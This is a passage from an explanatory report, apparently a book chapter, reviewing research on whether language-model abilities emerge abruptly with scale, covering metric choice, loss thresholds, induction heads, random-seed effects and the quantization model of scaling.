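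Yet progress has sped up even on measures that don't require a complete takeover. AISI measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI cannot tell by how much, because both models completed nearly all of its longest tasks, and only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

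## Do abilities really jump as models grow, or does the scoring make it look so?

Hacking agents seemed to improve more gradually when researchers counted completed steps rather than completed break-ins. The same scoring problem affects most of the reported jumps between small and large language models, because a test that gives no credit for partly right answers can make steady improvement look sudden. All-or-nothing scoring accounts for some of the best-known jumps and exaggerates others, but a few remain when researchers use finer scores.

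### The evidence for jumps

Wei and colleagues searched published results for tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and large ones scored clearly better. One example is a set of BIG-bench arithmetic problems that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score stayed close to zero in the smaller versions and began to rise with the 13-billion-parameter model, at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise began at about 10²³ FLOP. Only the full-size GPT-3 could add four- or five-digit numbers.

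The Word in Context test is a better example, because it doesn't require a long answer in which every part has to be right. The model reads two sentences and decides whether a word they share has the same meaning in both, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Even the largest GPT-3 stayed at chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which also reads from left to right, later beat chance just by being bigger. The improvement came between the 62-billion-parameter version, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, and the 540-billion-parameter version, which took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

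Many of these curves have few points. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter versions of two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, scored at chance, and the next size up of each scored far above it. But the larger Gopher used 43 times as much compute as the smaller one, and the larger Chinchilla 66 times as much. Scores could have risen gradually between those sizes.

Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, accepts that testing models at enough closely spaced sizes would probably give a smooth curve. But he argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the curve would still be flat before it rose, and that nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that jumps are hard to foresee, but it gives up the stronger claim that they are nearly instantaneous.

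To find out how common jumps are, Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 tasks then in BIG-bench. They found 67 tasks on which scores stayed near chance and then rose well above it, 58 on which scores improved smoothly, 45 on which no model beat chance, and 40 that fitted none of these patterns. Two of them sorted the tasks by eye, because they thought any fixed rule for "near chance" would be just as subjective. Jumps were not especially common in logical reasoning and were relatively rare in mathematics, even though some of the first examples had come from arithmetic.

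On 14 of the 67 tasks with jumps, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or differences in design may explain this.

### BIG-bench's measures of a jump

The researchers who built BIG-bench defined two numbers, breakthroughness and linearity, to describe how a score responds to scale. Suppose a family of models, ordered from smallest to largest, has scores y₁, y₂ and so on. Both measures start with the overall gain *I*, which is the highest score minus the lowest. It counts as negative if the lowest score belongs to a larger model than the highest one does. They then divide the gain by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models:

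$$\text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median}\,(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}} \qquad \text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean}\,(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}}$$

A single large step hardly affects the median but greatly increases the mean. If six models score 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, every step is 10 and both measures equal 5. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, breakthroughness rises to 50 and linearity falls to 2.4.

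Breakthroughness is very sensitive to small differences in the flat part of the curve. If the five weaker models in the second example had scored 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, breakthroughness would be 500 instead of 50, although the jump at the end would be almost the same. A test too coarse to detect small improvements in weak models will therefore exaggerate the breakthrough.

Both measures also describe only one series of training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used both measures to show that progress on the same task can look smooth or abrupt depending on the random seed.

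### The argument that scoring creates the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of score. They start from the scaling laws. If loss falls smoothly as models grow, then *p*, the chance of producing the right token, rises smoothly too. If an answer has *K* tokens and the score counts it only when all of them are right, then

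$$P(\text{exact match}) \approx p^K$$

This assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is not really true. They compare exact match with token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, remove or replace to correct the answer. On average this is about *K*(1 − *p*), so it falls roughly in proportion to the error rate per token.

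The table shows both scores for an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens, on average | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model's mistakes fall from five to two on average, but its exact-match score rises by only 11 points. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one mistake on average but adds 55 points.

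Small tests can hide early progress. On a test with 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1 per cent. A model with a true success rate of about 0.1 per cent has a 91 per cent chance of getting every question wrong. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.6 is six times as likely to give a perfect answer, but it will still score zero more than half the time. A test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of showing the weaker model succeed at least once. Someone who plots the results of the short test will probably see a flat line at zero and conclude that small models can't do the task.

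But exact-match scoring does not explain all of GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic. Its score on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 per cent between the two largest models. If the answers were three tokens long, the chance of getting each token right would have risen from 43 to 93 per cent, which is less dramatic but still a big change between neighbouring models.

The improvement looks even more unusual when expressed as loss. Under the same assumptions, the loss on the answers fell by a factor of 11, however many tokens they contained. This factor is rough, and a smaller change in loss could produce the same scores if the model always picks its most probable token. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, the average loss on ordinary text falls by only about 18 per cent for the same increase in size. The difference doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who use the scaling law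 only as an illustration, but it's still unclear why arithmetic improved so much faster than prediction in general.

### Testing the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, which they could query directly. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the input. When the answers had four or five digits, the exact-match scores jumped as the models grew. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, and the jump disappeared.

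They also generated more test questions. On the larger test, every model did better than chance even when scored by exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as *p* to the power of *K* predicts. This is their most convincing evidence, because it shows that the small models already had some of the ability and the original tests were too small to detect it.

The evidence that the improvement was smooth is weaker, because only four model sizes were available, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next one.

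For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues relied on published results. At most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scoring methods ever showed a possible jump, by the benchmark's own "breakthroughness" measure. They also examined Jason Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities, where more than 92 per cent of the BIG-bench cases used either exact match or multiple-choice grading, which gives a point when the right option gets the highest probability.

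The 92 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those two scores. If nearly all of them do, nearly all jumps would appear under those scores even if the scoring did not cause them. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the jumps do not appear under the other scores.

They also warn that some jumps may be flukes. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families, there are many places for a chance jump to appear. (The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, but these figures multiply to about 88,000.)

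Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. In another experiment, networks classified handwritten characters, and accuracy improved steadily with size. When the researchers gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly, the score jumped.

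These experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, but not that it created the ones in language models. Researchers also disagree somewhat about which jumps need explaining. Schaeffer and colleagues compare their artificial jump on photographs with a published one on a BIG-bench task about the periodic table, but Wei and colleagues had listed that task as improving smoothly.

The paper concludes, more modestly than its title suggests, that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages. It explicitly leaves open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities.

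### Why do multiple-choice scores jump?

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in 2022. They agreed that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress on long answers, but called this "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also appear on tests such as Word in Context, where the model only has to choose an option.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading also has a sharp threshold. If a model gives the right option a probability of 29 per cent and a wrong one 30 per cent, it gets no credit, but moving two percentage points from the wrong option to the right one would earn full marks. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares such thresholds to a hurdle. An athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply once the jumps approach that height.

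This works well for a single question but less well for a whole test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, writes the score of a model at scale *s* as

$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$$

where *Z* is an underlying continuous score and τ is the threshold for getting credit. If questions differ a lot in difficulty, they cross the threshold at different model sizes and the total rises gradually, just as a mixed group of athletes would clear the hurdle one after another. For the total to jump, many questions have to cross at about the same size. The threshold can't explain that by itself.

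Wei and colleagues also looked at the loss on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped. On all six, the loss improved while the scores were still flat, so the small models were getting better in some way. But the researchers found no simple pattern in the loss that predicted where the scores would start to rise.

On the three multiple-choice tasks among these, the loss fell for both the right and the wrong options. This can happen because larger models less often give an option a probability close to zero. The losses for right and wrong options separated only beyond a certain model size, and the scores then rose. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found much the same in another set of models, on six BIG-bench tasks chosen because they showed breakthroughs. A falling loss on the right answer can therefore be misleading on a multiple-choice test, where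 the model must give that answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

Another of Wei and colleagues' checks is less persuasive. They scored three tasks with written answers using metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count words or runs of words that match a reference answer. The jumps remained. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU and ROUGE fall steeply when a model makes slightly more errors. BLEU can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because it also looks for matching runs of four words.

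### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested the models on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of size.

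On eight of the question sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, the models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and only then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and math word problems in each language.

To check whether scoring was responsible, the researchers rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous measures. The first, the probability the model gave to the right option, showed the same threshold. The second was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better.

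The Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not real progress. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100 per cent gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25 per cent gets 0.75, which is better because lower scores are better, but it is no more able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of that ability.

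Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had plotted. Only the largest LaMDA model scored better than it would have by giving every option equal probability, so the apparently smooth improvement in the smaller models was probably a fall in overconfidence. Du and colleagues had to guess how the published scores had been adjusted for the number of options. If they guessed right, this result is a serious problem for the claim that LaMDA's jumps vanish under a continuous score.

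In their own results, scores started climbing once the loss fell below 2.2, but gradually rather than suddenly. They used continuous measures on only two of the four benchmarks. The 2.2 figure applies only to their mixture of text and their tokenizer, so it can't be compared with the losses of other models.

The threshold on exams might be partly due to their format. Zhao and colleagues attribute jumps on MMLU to models learning to give answers in the required form. But this doesn't easily explain why word problems, which aren't multiple choice, had the same threshold, or why scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar question format to MMLU, improved smoothly from the beginning. Du and colleagues think the difference is that the four tests with a threshold are harder.

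### When gains and losses cancel out

A flat average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks where earlier models had shown jumps. They used a variant of the Brier score that depends only on the right option's share of the total probability a model gives to the available options.

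They then grouped the questions by difficulty, for example dividing MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten equal groups. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse and later improved, while performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again. At first the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score hardly moved. It began to rise steeply at about the point where performance on the easy questions started to improve for the second time.

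One of the hard questions is which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Smaller models gave this option an average probability of 18 per cent and gave 29 per cent to its opposite, from hot to cold without external energy. They seem to have ignored the word "doesn't". A model that has learned a little physics but not how to handle the negation will do worse on this question than one that has learned neither, so a lower score can be a sign of learning.

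The way Wu and Lo grouped the questions may have produced part of this pattern. They called a question easy if models below the threshold did well on it. Suppose very small models spread their probability evenly across the options, while somewhat larger ones guess more confidently and tend to share the same biases. The questions these larger models happen to guess right will end up in the easy group and the others in the hard group. Performance will then seem to improve with size on the easy questions and get worse on the hard ones, even if the larger models have learned nothing more about the answers. One question in the easiest group asks roughly how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Smaller models gave 44 per cent to the first option and less to each one after it, which could reflect knowledge or just a preference for options near the top.

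Cancellation would explain the flat part of the curve in either case. Wu and Lo say this explanation may not apply to every benchmark with a jump, and their method does not yet extend to written answers.

Their results before any grouping are more relevant to the dispute over scoring. With the finer score, the jump on a set of questions in Persian, one of Wei and colleagues' eight main examples, became a smooth rise. But scores on MMLU and a multiple-choice arithmetic test still rose sharply.

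### Which jumps remain, and which score matters?

The table gathers what happened when researchers replaced the usual score with a finer one.

| Task | Result with a finer score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit addition | Smooth, across four models | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Questions in Persian | Smooth | Wu and Lo |
| Four multiple-choice tasks with LaMDA | Smooth, but only the largest model seems to beat an even guess | Schaeffer and colleagues; Du and colleagues |
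| Converting phonetic script | Earlier improvement, but still a clear bend | Wei |
| MMLU | Flat or nearly flat, then rising | Du and colleagues; Wu and Lo |
| C-Eval | Flat, then rising | Du and colleagues |
| Multiple-choice arithmetic | Still a sharp rise | Wu and Lo |

Schaeffer and colleagues are therefore right that a jump in an exact-match score is weak evidence of a jump in the model's ability. Anyone reporting such a jump should at least try a finer score and a larger test. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends separating questions by difficulty and varying the prompts.

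But some jumps remain even with better scoring. Average loss and the underlying measures for some tasks follow a smooth, predictable curve, but the results for MMLU and C-Eval contradict this as a general rule. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states it as one, although it also calls the suddenness contested. Much smaller models provide counterexamples too. Baherwani and colleagues found sharp rises across model sizes in the probability of the right token, a measure with no cutoff. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

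The remaining jumps are less extreme than the original descriptions suggested. Most show little or no progress for a while, then fairly fast improvement. No experiment has tracked one through a closely spaced series of large models.

Even a jump that comes entirely from scoring can matter to the people who use a model, because a gradual gain in accuracy can make it suddenly more useful. Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and 37 is no more useful than any other wrong answer. The same goes for a bank account number or a computer command. If a model gets 90 per cent of tokens right, about two thirds of its ten-token answers will contain a mistake, and the user may have to check all of them. At 99 per cent, only about one answer in ten will be wrong.

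A researcher forecasting progress needs a different score that detects improvement before it becomes useful. This finer score only helps if it reliably predicts the one users care about. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained which scores would rise abruptly, or when. In that sense, she said, the abilities remained unpredictable. Researchers have since made some progress in predicting them.

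For many tasks, partial credit is also the fairest measure of what a user gets. One badly chosen word does little harm to a 200-word news article, but one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. This may partly explain why GPT-3's prose seemed to improve gradually with size while its arithmetic seemed to appear all at once.

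## Does anything change abruptly inside the model?

Some jumps still appear when performance is scored in finer steps, so researchers have looked for matching changes inside the models. In small models, they have found parts that form within a short stretch of training and abilities that appear at the same time. The timing depends partly on chance. Averaging over many training runs or skills hides most of these changes, which would explain how a model can learn abruptly while its loss falls smoothly.

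### Induction heads

Transformers draw on earlier text through components called attention heads. For each token it processes, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and copies information mostly from those with the highest weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern. Each layer of a model usually has several heads, and later layers work on the results of earlier ones.

An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared in the input. Suppose the input is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers can work out that "sat" is likely to come next:

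1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each token some information about the token before it. The word "sat" now carries a record that it followed "cat".
2. When the model processes the last "cat", the induction head gives a high weight to the token that followed "cat" before, which is "sat".
3. The induction head then raises the probability of "sat" as the next word.

After the model adds "sat", the same steps produce "on", and so on to the end of the sentence. The rule works for any tokens, whatever they mean. Olsson and colleagues therefore test for induction heads by giving a model a random string of tokens twice in a row. The model can't have memorised the string in training, so it has to use the first copy to predict the second.

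They suspect that looser versions of these heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most of a large model's ability to learn from its input. Their first evidence is that induction heads formed in the same short window, early in training, in which models became much better at using earlier text. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss, whereas the effect of learning something like arithmetic would be far too small to see there. The two-step circuit also needs at least two layers, which would explain why one-layer models never learned to use earlier text well.

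The models' predictions also changed in the expected way. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Timing alone can't show that the heads cause the improvement. Models might learn some more general way of combining layers at that point, which would produce both the heads and the better predictions. Olsson and colleagues also had only 15 snapshots of training to compare for the large models.

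The researchers therefore changed the model design so that each head could use information about the previous token directly, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models then gained the ability, and deeper models gained it earlier than before. The researchers also switched off induction heads in small trained models, and the simplest of these lost almost all of the ability.

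They did not switch off heads in their largest models, but *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports a similar test on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models had to predict artificial sequences. With their induction heads switched off, the two smaller models did no better than chance, and the largest did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

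Induction heads clearly matter for continuing patterns, even in fairly large models, but their role in few-shot prompting is less certain. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites research by Yin and Steinhardt, who attribute the ability to learn tasks from examples to a different set of heads. Induction heads also form early in both small and large models, so their presence can't explain why GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers when its smaller versions mostly could not.

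### When the heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters and also examined public ones with up to 7 billion. They found that a simple formula predicts when induction heads begin to form:

$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38}$$

*N* is the number of training tokens the model has processed by then. *B* is the number of passages it processes for each adjustment of its parameters, and *C* is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 adjustments. With 512 passages of the same length, it gives about 407 million tokens but only 780 adjustments.

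The predictions matched the observed points closely, with a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. The window that Olsson and colleagues found therefore depends partly on their training settings.

Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. They are useful only if a pair of tokens that has occurred once is likely to occur again, and short passages contain few such repeats. When Aoyama and colleagues cut the passages to 16 tokens or fewer, the heads never formed. The team also generated artificial text, controlling how often the first token of an earlier pair returned and how reliably the second token followed it. Heads formed when both were high enough. Near the boundary, a small change in the text determined whether they formed, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency.

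### Moving an attention pattern back in time

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the internal change behind particular abilities in the Pythia models described earlier. The models had to repeat a list of numbers, complete a word that had already appeared in the input, continue a numbered list, and work out who receives something. For example, the next word after "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" should be "Mary".

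The results on the three new tasks resembled those for the list of numbers, with abrupt rises that came earlier on average in larger models. The task with Mary and John was the hardest, and most runs with models about the size of the smallest GPT-2 never learned it.

The researchers then took two consecutive saved copies of a model, one from just before an ability appeared and one from just after. They gave both the same input and made one attention head in the earlier copy use the attention pattern of the same head in the later copy, leaving everything else in the earlier copy unchanged. They repeated this for each head to see which patterns most raised the probability of the right answer, excluding heads that only put more weight on the first token.

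Copying the 16 most helpful patterns at once recovered most of the ability. The earlier model could evidently do most of the remaining work already but didn't attend to the right tokens. In the number task, one of the important heads attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy, much like the two heads in the example with the cat. In the sentence about Mary and John, one head had put a lot of weight on "John" and switched to "Mary".

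This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, because changing the attention patterns changed the answer. But the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on that input, so the result probably overstates how well a few heads explain a whole ability. In a check on the copying task with the 410-million-parameter models, two different inputs shared an average of 6 of their 16 most important heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The ability also appeared at different times for different inputs, so a benchmark score averaged over many questions should improve more gradually than performance on any single question.

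Baherwani and colleagues studied why a model can take so long to find the right pattern, using an artificial task in which each output bit depends on a few input bits that the model has to identify. In one version, each output depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped as the model learned one output after another. The models could learn every version of the task with eight input bits, but with 32 they learned almost none of them within 10,000 training steps.

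When the researchers pushed the heads towards the right bits, the models learned smoothly and almost at once, without the long delays. The hard part was therefore finding the pattern, since the calculation that follows is easy. Adding heads also helped. The researchers suggest that each head searches separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the pattern early. This may be one reason larger models acquire abilities sooner.

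Size mattered here, but Aoyama and colleagues found that it made no difference to when induction heads begin to form. They also noticed that the right token becomes the model's first choice slightly later. Larger models might complete that second stage faster, or find the other patterns a task needs sooner. Either could explain the different results, but neither experiment tested this.

### How chance can produce a jump

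Most published comparisons use one training run for each model size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed. The training problems used numbers of up to 35 digits, with the answer written backwards to make the task easier, and the test used 40-digit numbers.

At many model sizes, runs either learned a method that worked on longer numbers or failed almost completely. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs, but the most common score across all runs jumped from very low to high.

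As a made-up example of how this happens, suppose that a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed one 5 per cent, and that the chance of success rises from 10 to 90 per cent over five model sizes.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Score in one possible series of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| Third | 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
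| Fourth | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The average rises by 17 points at each step. But someone who trains only one model of each size can never see a score of 47.5, because every run scores either 5 or 90. In 57 per cent of such series, the score jumps 85 points once and stays there. In another 41 per cent it falls at least once as the models get larger, and in the remaining 2 per cent it doesn't change. Repeating the experiment with new seeds would often move the jump to a different model size.

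Using the same seed for every model size doesn't help. Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting values a seed produces in a small model have no meaningful relation to those it produces in a larger one.

An all-or-nothing score could have created the two groups by itself, so the researchers also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. One bad digit still determines the result, but this measure has no cutoff, so it changes gradually when the model's predictions do. The runs still formed two groups by this measure.

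One change with size really was abrupt. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two heads per layer in the experiment that varied width. This ability does seem to require a minimum model size, as Wei and colleagues' account of emergence would suggest. But most runs succeed only at larger sizes, so a single series of models would probably overestimate the minimum.

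Training hundreds of large language models from scratch for such a test is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, trained 80 such copies on each of several mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, and tested them on MMLU.

When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies of the version with half a billion parameters scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, one group of copies was still near zero, while the other scored at least the 25 per cent that guessing would give. Above 20 per cent, all 80 copies were at about the level of guessing or better. Every copy of the version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level with only 10 per cent of questions in the mixture. The smaller model's copies also split into two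 groups in their loss on the test questions, but not in their loss on the training text.

The failed copies scored near zero, which is worse than guessing, so they weren't giving valid answers. The split was therefore mainly between models that had learned to answer in the right form and models that hadn't, and it is much weaker evidence of whether they knew the answers. The copies are a reasonable substitute for independent runs, but they kept most of what Qwen2.5 had learned before, so the chance of success might change differently in models trained from scratch.

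OpenAI released results for one GPT-3 model of each size, so nobody can tell from the published scores whether the 13-billion-parameter model's score of about 8 per cent on three-digit addition was typical for its size. Another run with a different random seed might have done much better.

If chance often creates jumps, they should fade when researchers average over many models. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang that used public results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' idea but isn't a clean test of it, because the models also differed in design and training data, and averaging over those differences would blur a real threshold too.

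### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

If models learn skills abruptly, it's not obvious why their loss follows a smooth scaling law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an answer in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that predicting text requires a great many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, each of which a model has either learned or not. They call these "quanta", after the indivisible packets of energy in physics.

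Suppose that each prediction depends on one skill, and rank the skills from the most to the least common. Skill number *k* matters for a share of predictions that falls as a power of its rank:

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose also that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it, and that models learn the most common skills first. After a model has learned *n* of them, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the combined share of all the rest:

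$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

L_∞ is the loss that would remain after the model had learned everything. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, then *n* grows in proportion to the model's size, and the loss falls as a power of size, the same kind of curve that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076. At 0.083, the most common skill would matter for about 8 per cent of predictions and the thousandth most common for about one in 22,000. A model could therefore acquire the thousandth skill all at once without visibly changing its overall loss. Induction heads would be an exception, because text repeats itself so often that they affect a large share of predictions.

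The researchers built a set of 500 puzzles to test the idea. Each input contained a label identifying the puzzle and a string of 100 bits, and the network had to say whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. By the researchers' formula, the most common puzzle made up about 35 per cent of the examples and the hundredth most common about 0.05 per cent.

On each puzzle, the loss stayed level for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of how common the puzzles were, and the total loss fell smoothly. Larger networks also solved more of the puzzles. This shows that many small jumps can produce a scaling law, but the researchers designed the data to have the right structure, which ordinary text may not have.

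Michaud and colleagues then looked at how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted individual tokens in ordinary text. The loss dropped sharply at one model size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, each of which a model learns at a different point. Models that improved gradually, without separate skills, would produce the same results, and the researchers concede that this may be the simpler explanation. They also did not have models trained from several random seeds at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance.

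They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same parts of the model. In one group, the model was continuing a numerical sequence. If the theory is right, group size should fall as a power of the group's rank, with an exponent of about 1.08. They measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with the theory's value but also with many others.

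Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models abruptly learn to continue a numbered list, which supports the idea of abrupt learning for one skill. However, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, a 2024 paper that extends Michaud and colleagues' model, suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. Both views predict a smooth loss curve, so the curve can't be used to choose between them.

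### Are these really new abilities?

Lu and colleagues have argued that most supposedly emergent abilities come from one ability, learning from context, combined with memory and a command of language. Their experiments covered 22 tasks and four families of models, including GPT-3, according to Berti and colleagues. Without worked examples in the input, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can memorise, and the other tested grammar with invented words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the models showed no sign of genuine reasoning.

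If this is right, many jumps may have a single cause, since a model that suddenly became able to use worked examples would improve on many tests at once. Researchers should then be careful about counting each jump as a separate discovery, though they would still need to explain the shared cause.

Another experiment in Berti and colleagues' survey shows how much can depend on learning from context. Elhady and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, further in Basque. One copy received only Basque text, while the other received a mix that included 20 per cent English. The two copies ended up predicting Basque equally well. On multiple-choice questions, however, the copy with English improved by eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain. Within its first 2,000 steps, the Basque-only copy had lost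 almost all its ability to learn from examples in context. The result supports Lu and colleagues' emphasis on that ability. It also limits Du and colleagues' claim that models with the same loss perform about equally well, at least for models retrained on a new language.

Berti and colleagues doubt that Lu and colleagues' conclusion applies to later models, because those models do far better at mathematics and science. That is a fair reason to repeat the experiments, but higher scores alone can't show how a model arrives at its answers.

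Krakauer and colleagues use the word "emergence" only for changes that make a simpler description of a system possible. They are especially cautious about applying it to trained systems, because training adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit a huge body of text, whereas water molecules form waves without any such adjustment. They also would not call it emergence when a complicated program suddenly starts working because someone has added its last missing piece.

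Induction heads come fairly close to meeting this standard. The rule they follow is short, it predicts what the model will do with tokens that never appeared together in its training data, and removing the heads changes the result. But the rule describes only a narrow part of what a language model does.

Berti and colleagues describe a more general mechanism for handling abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. Researchers found it in three families of models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Some attention heads convert the tokens into abstract symbols, others continue the pattern in those symbols, and a third group converts the result back into a token. GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters lack a robust version of the first group and do badly on such patterns. This is probably the best evidence in the survey that larger models work differently inside. It doesn't show a sudden change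 with size, though, because GPT-2 is also older and was trained on different text.

The clearest experiments on abrupt learning used small models and simple tasks. Baherwani and colleagues say it's an open question whether their findings hold for models with more than a billion parameters or for more sophisticated abilities. None of the studies described here looked inside a model while it wrote a phishing email or broke into a computer, so they offer no evidence that an internal jump produced either ability. Both tasks draw on many skills, and if a model learned those skills at different times, Michaud and colleagues' theory would predict gradual improvement. Outside researchers can't look for a sudden internal change between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI has not released the parameters of those models.

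## Why can a small improvement suddenly make a long task possible?

A model that improves gradually at every skill a task requires can still go, within a year or two, from nearly always failing the task to usually completing it. This happens when the task has many steps and one failed step ruins the result.

### Tasks that pay only when every step works

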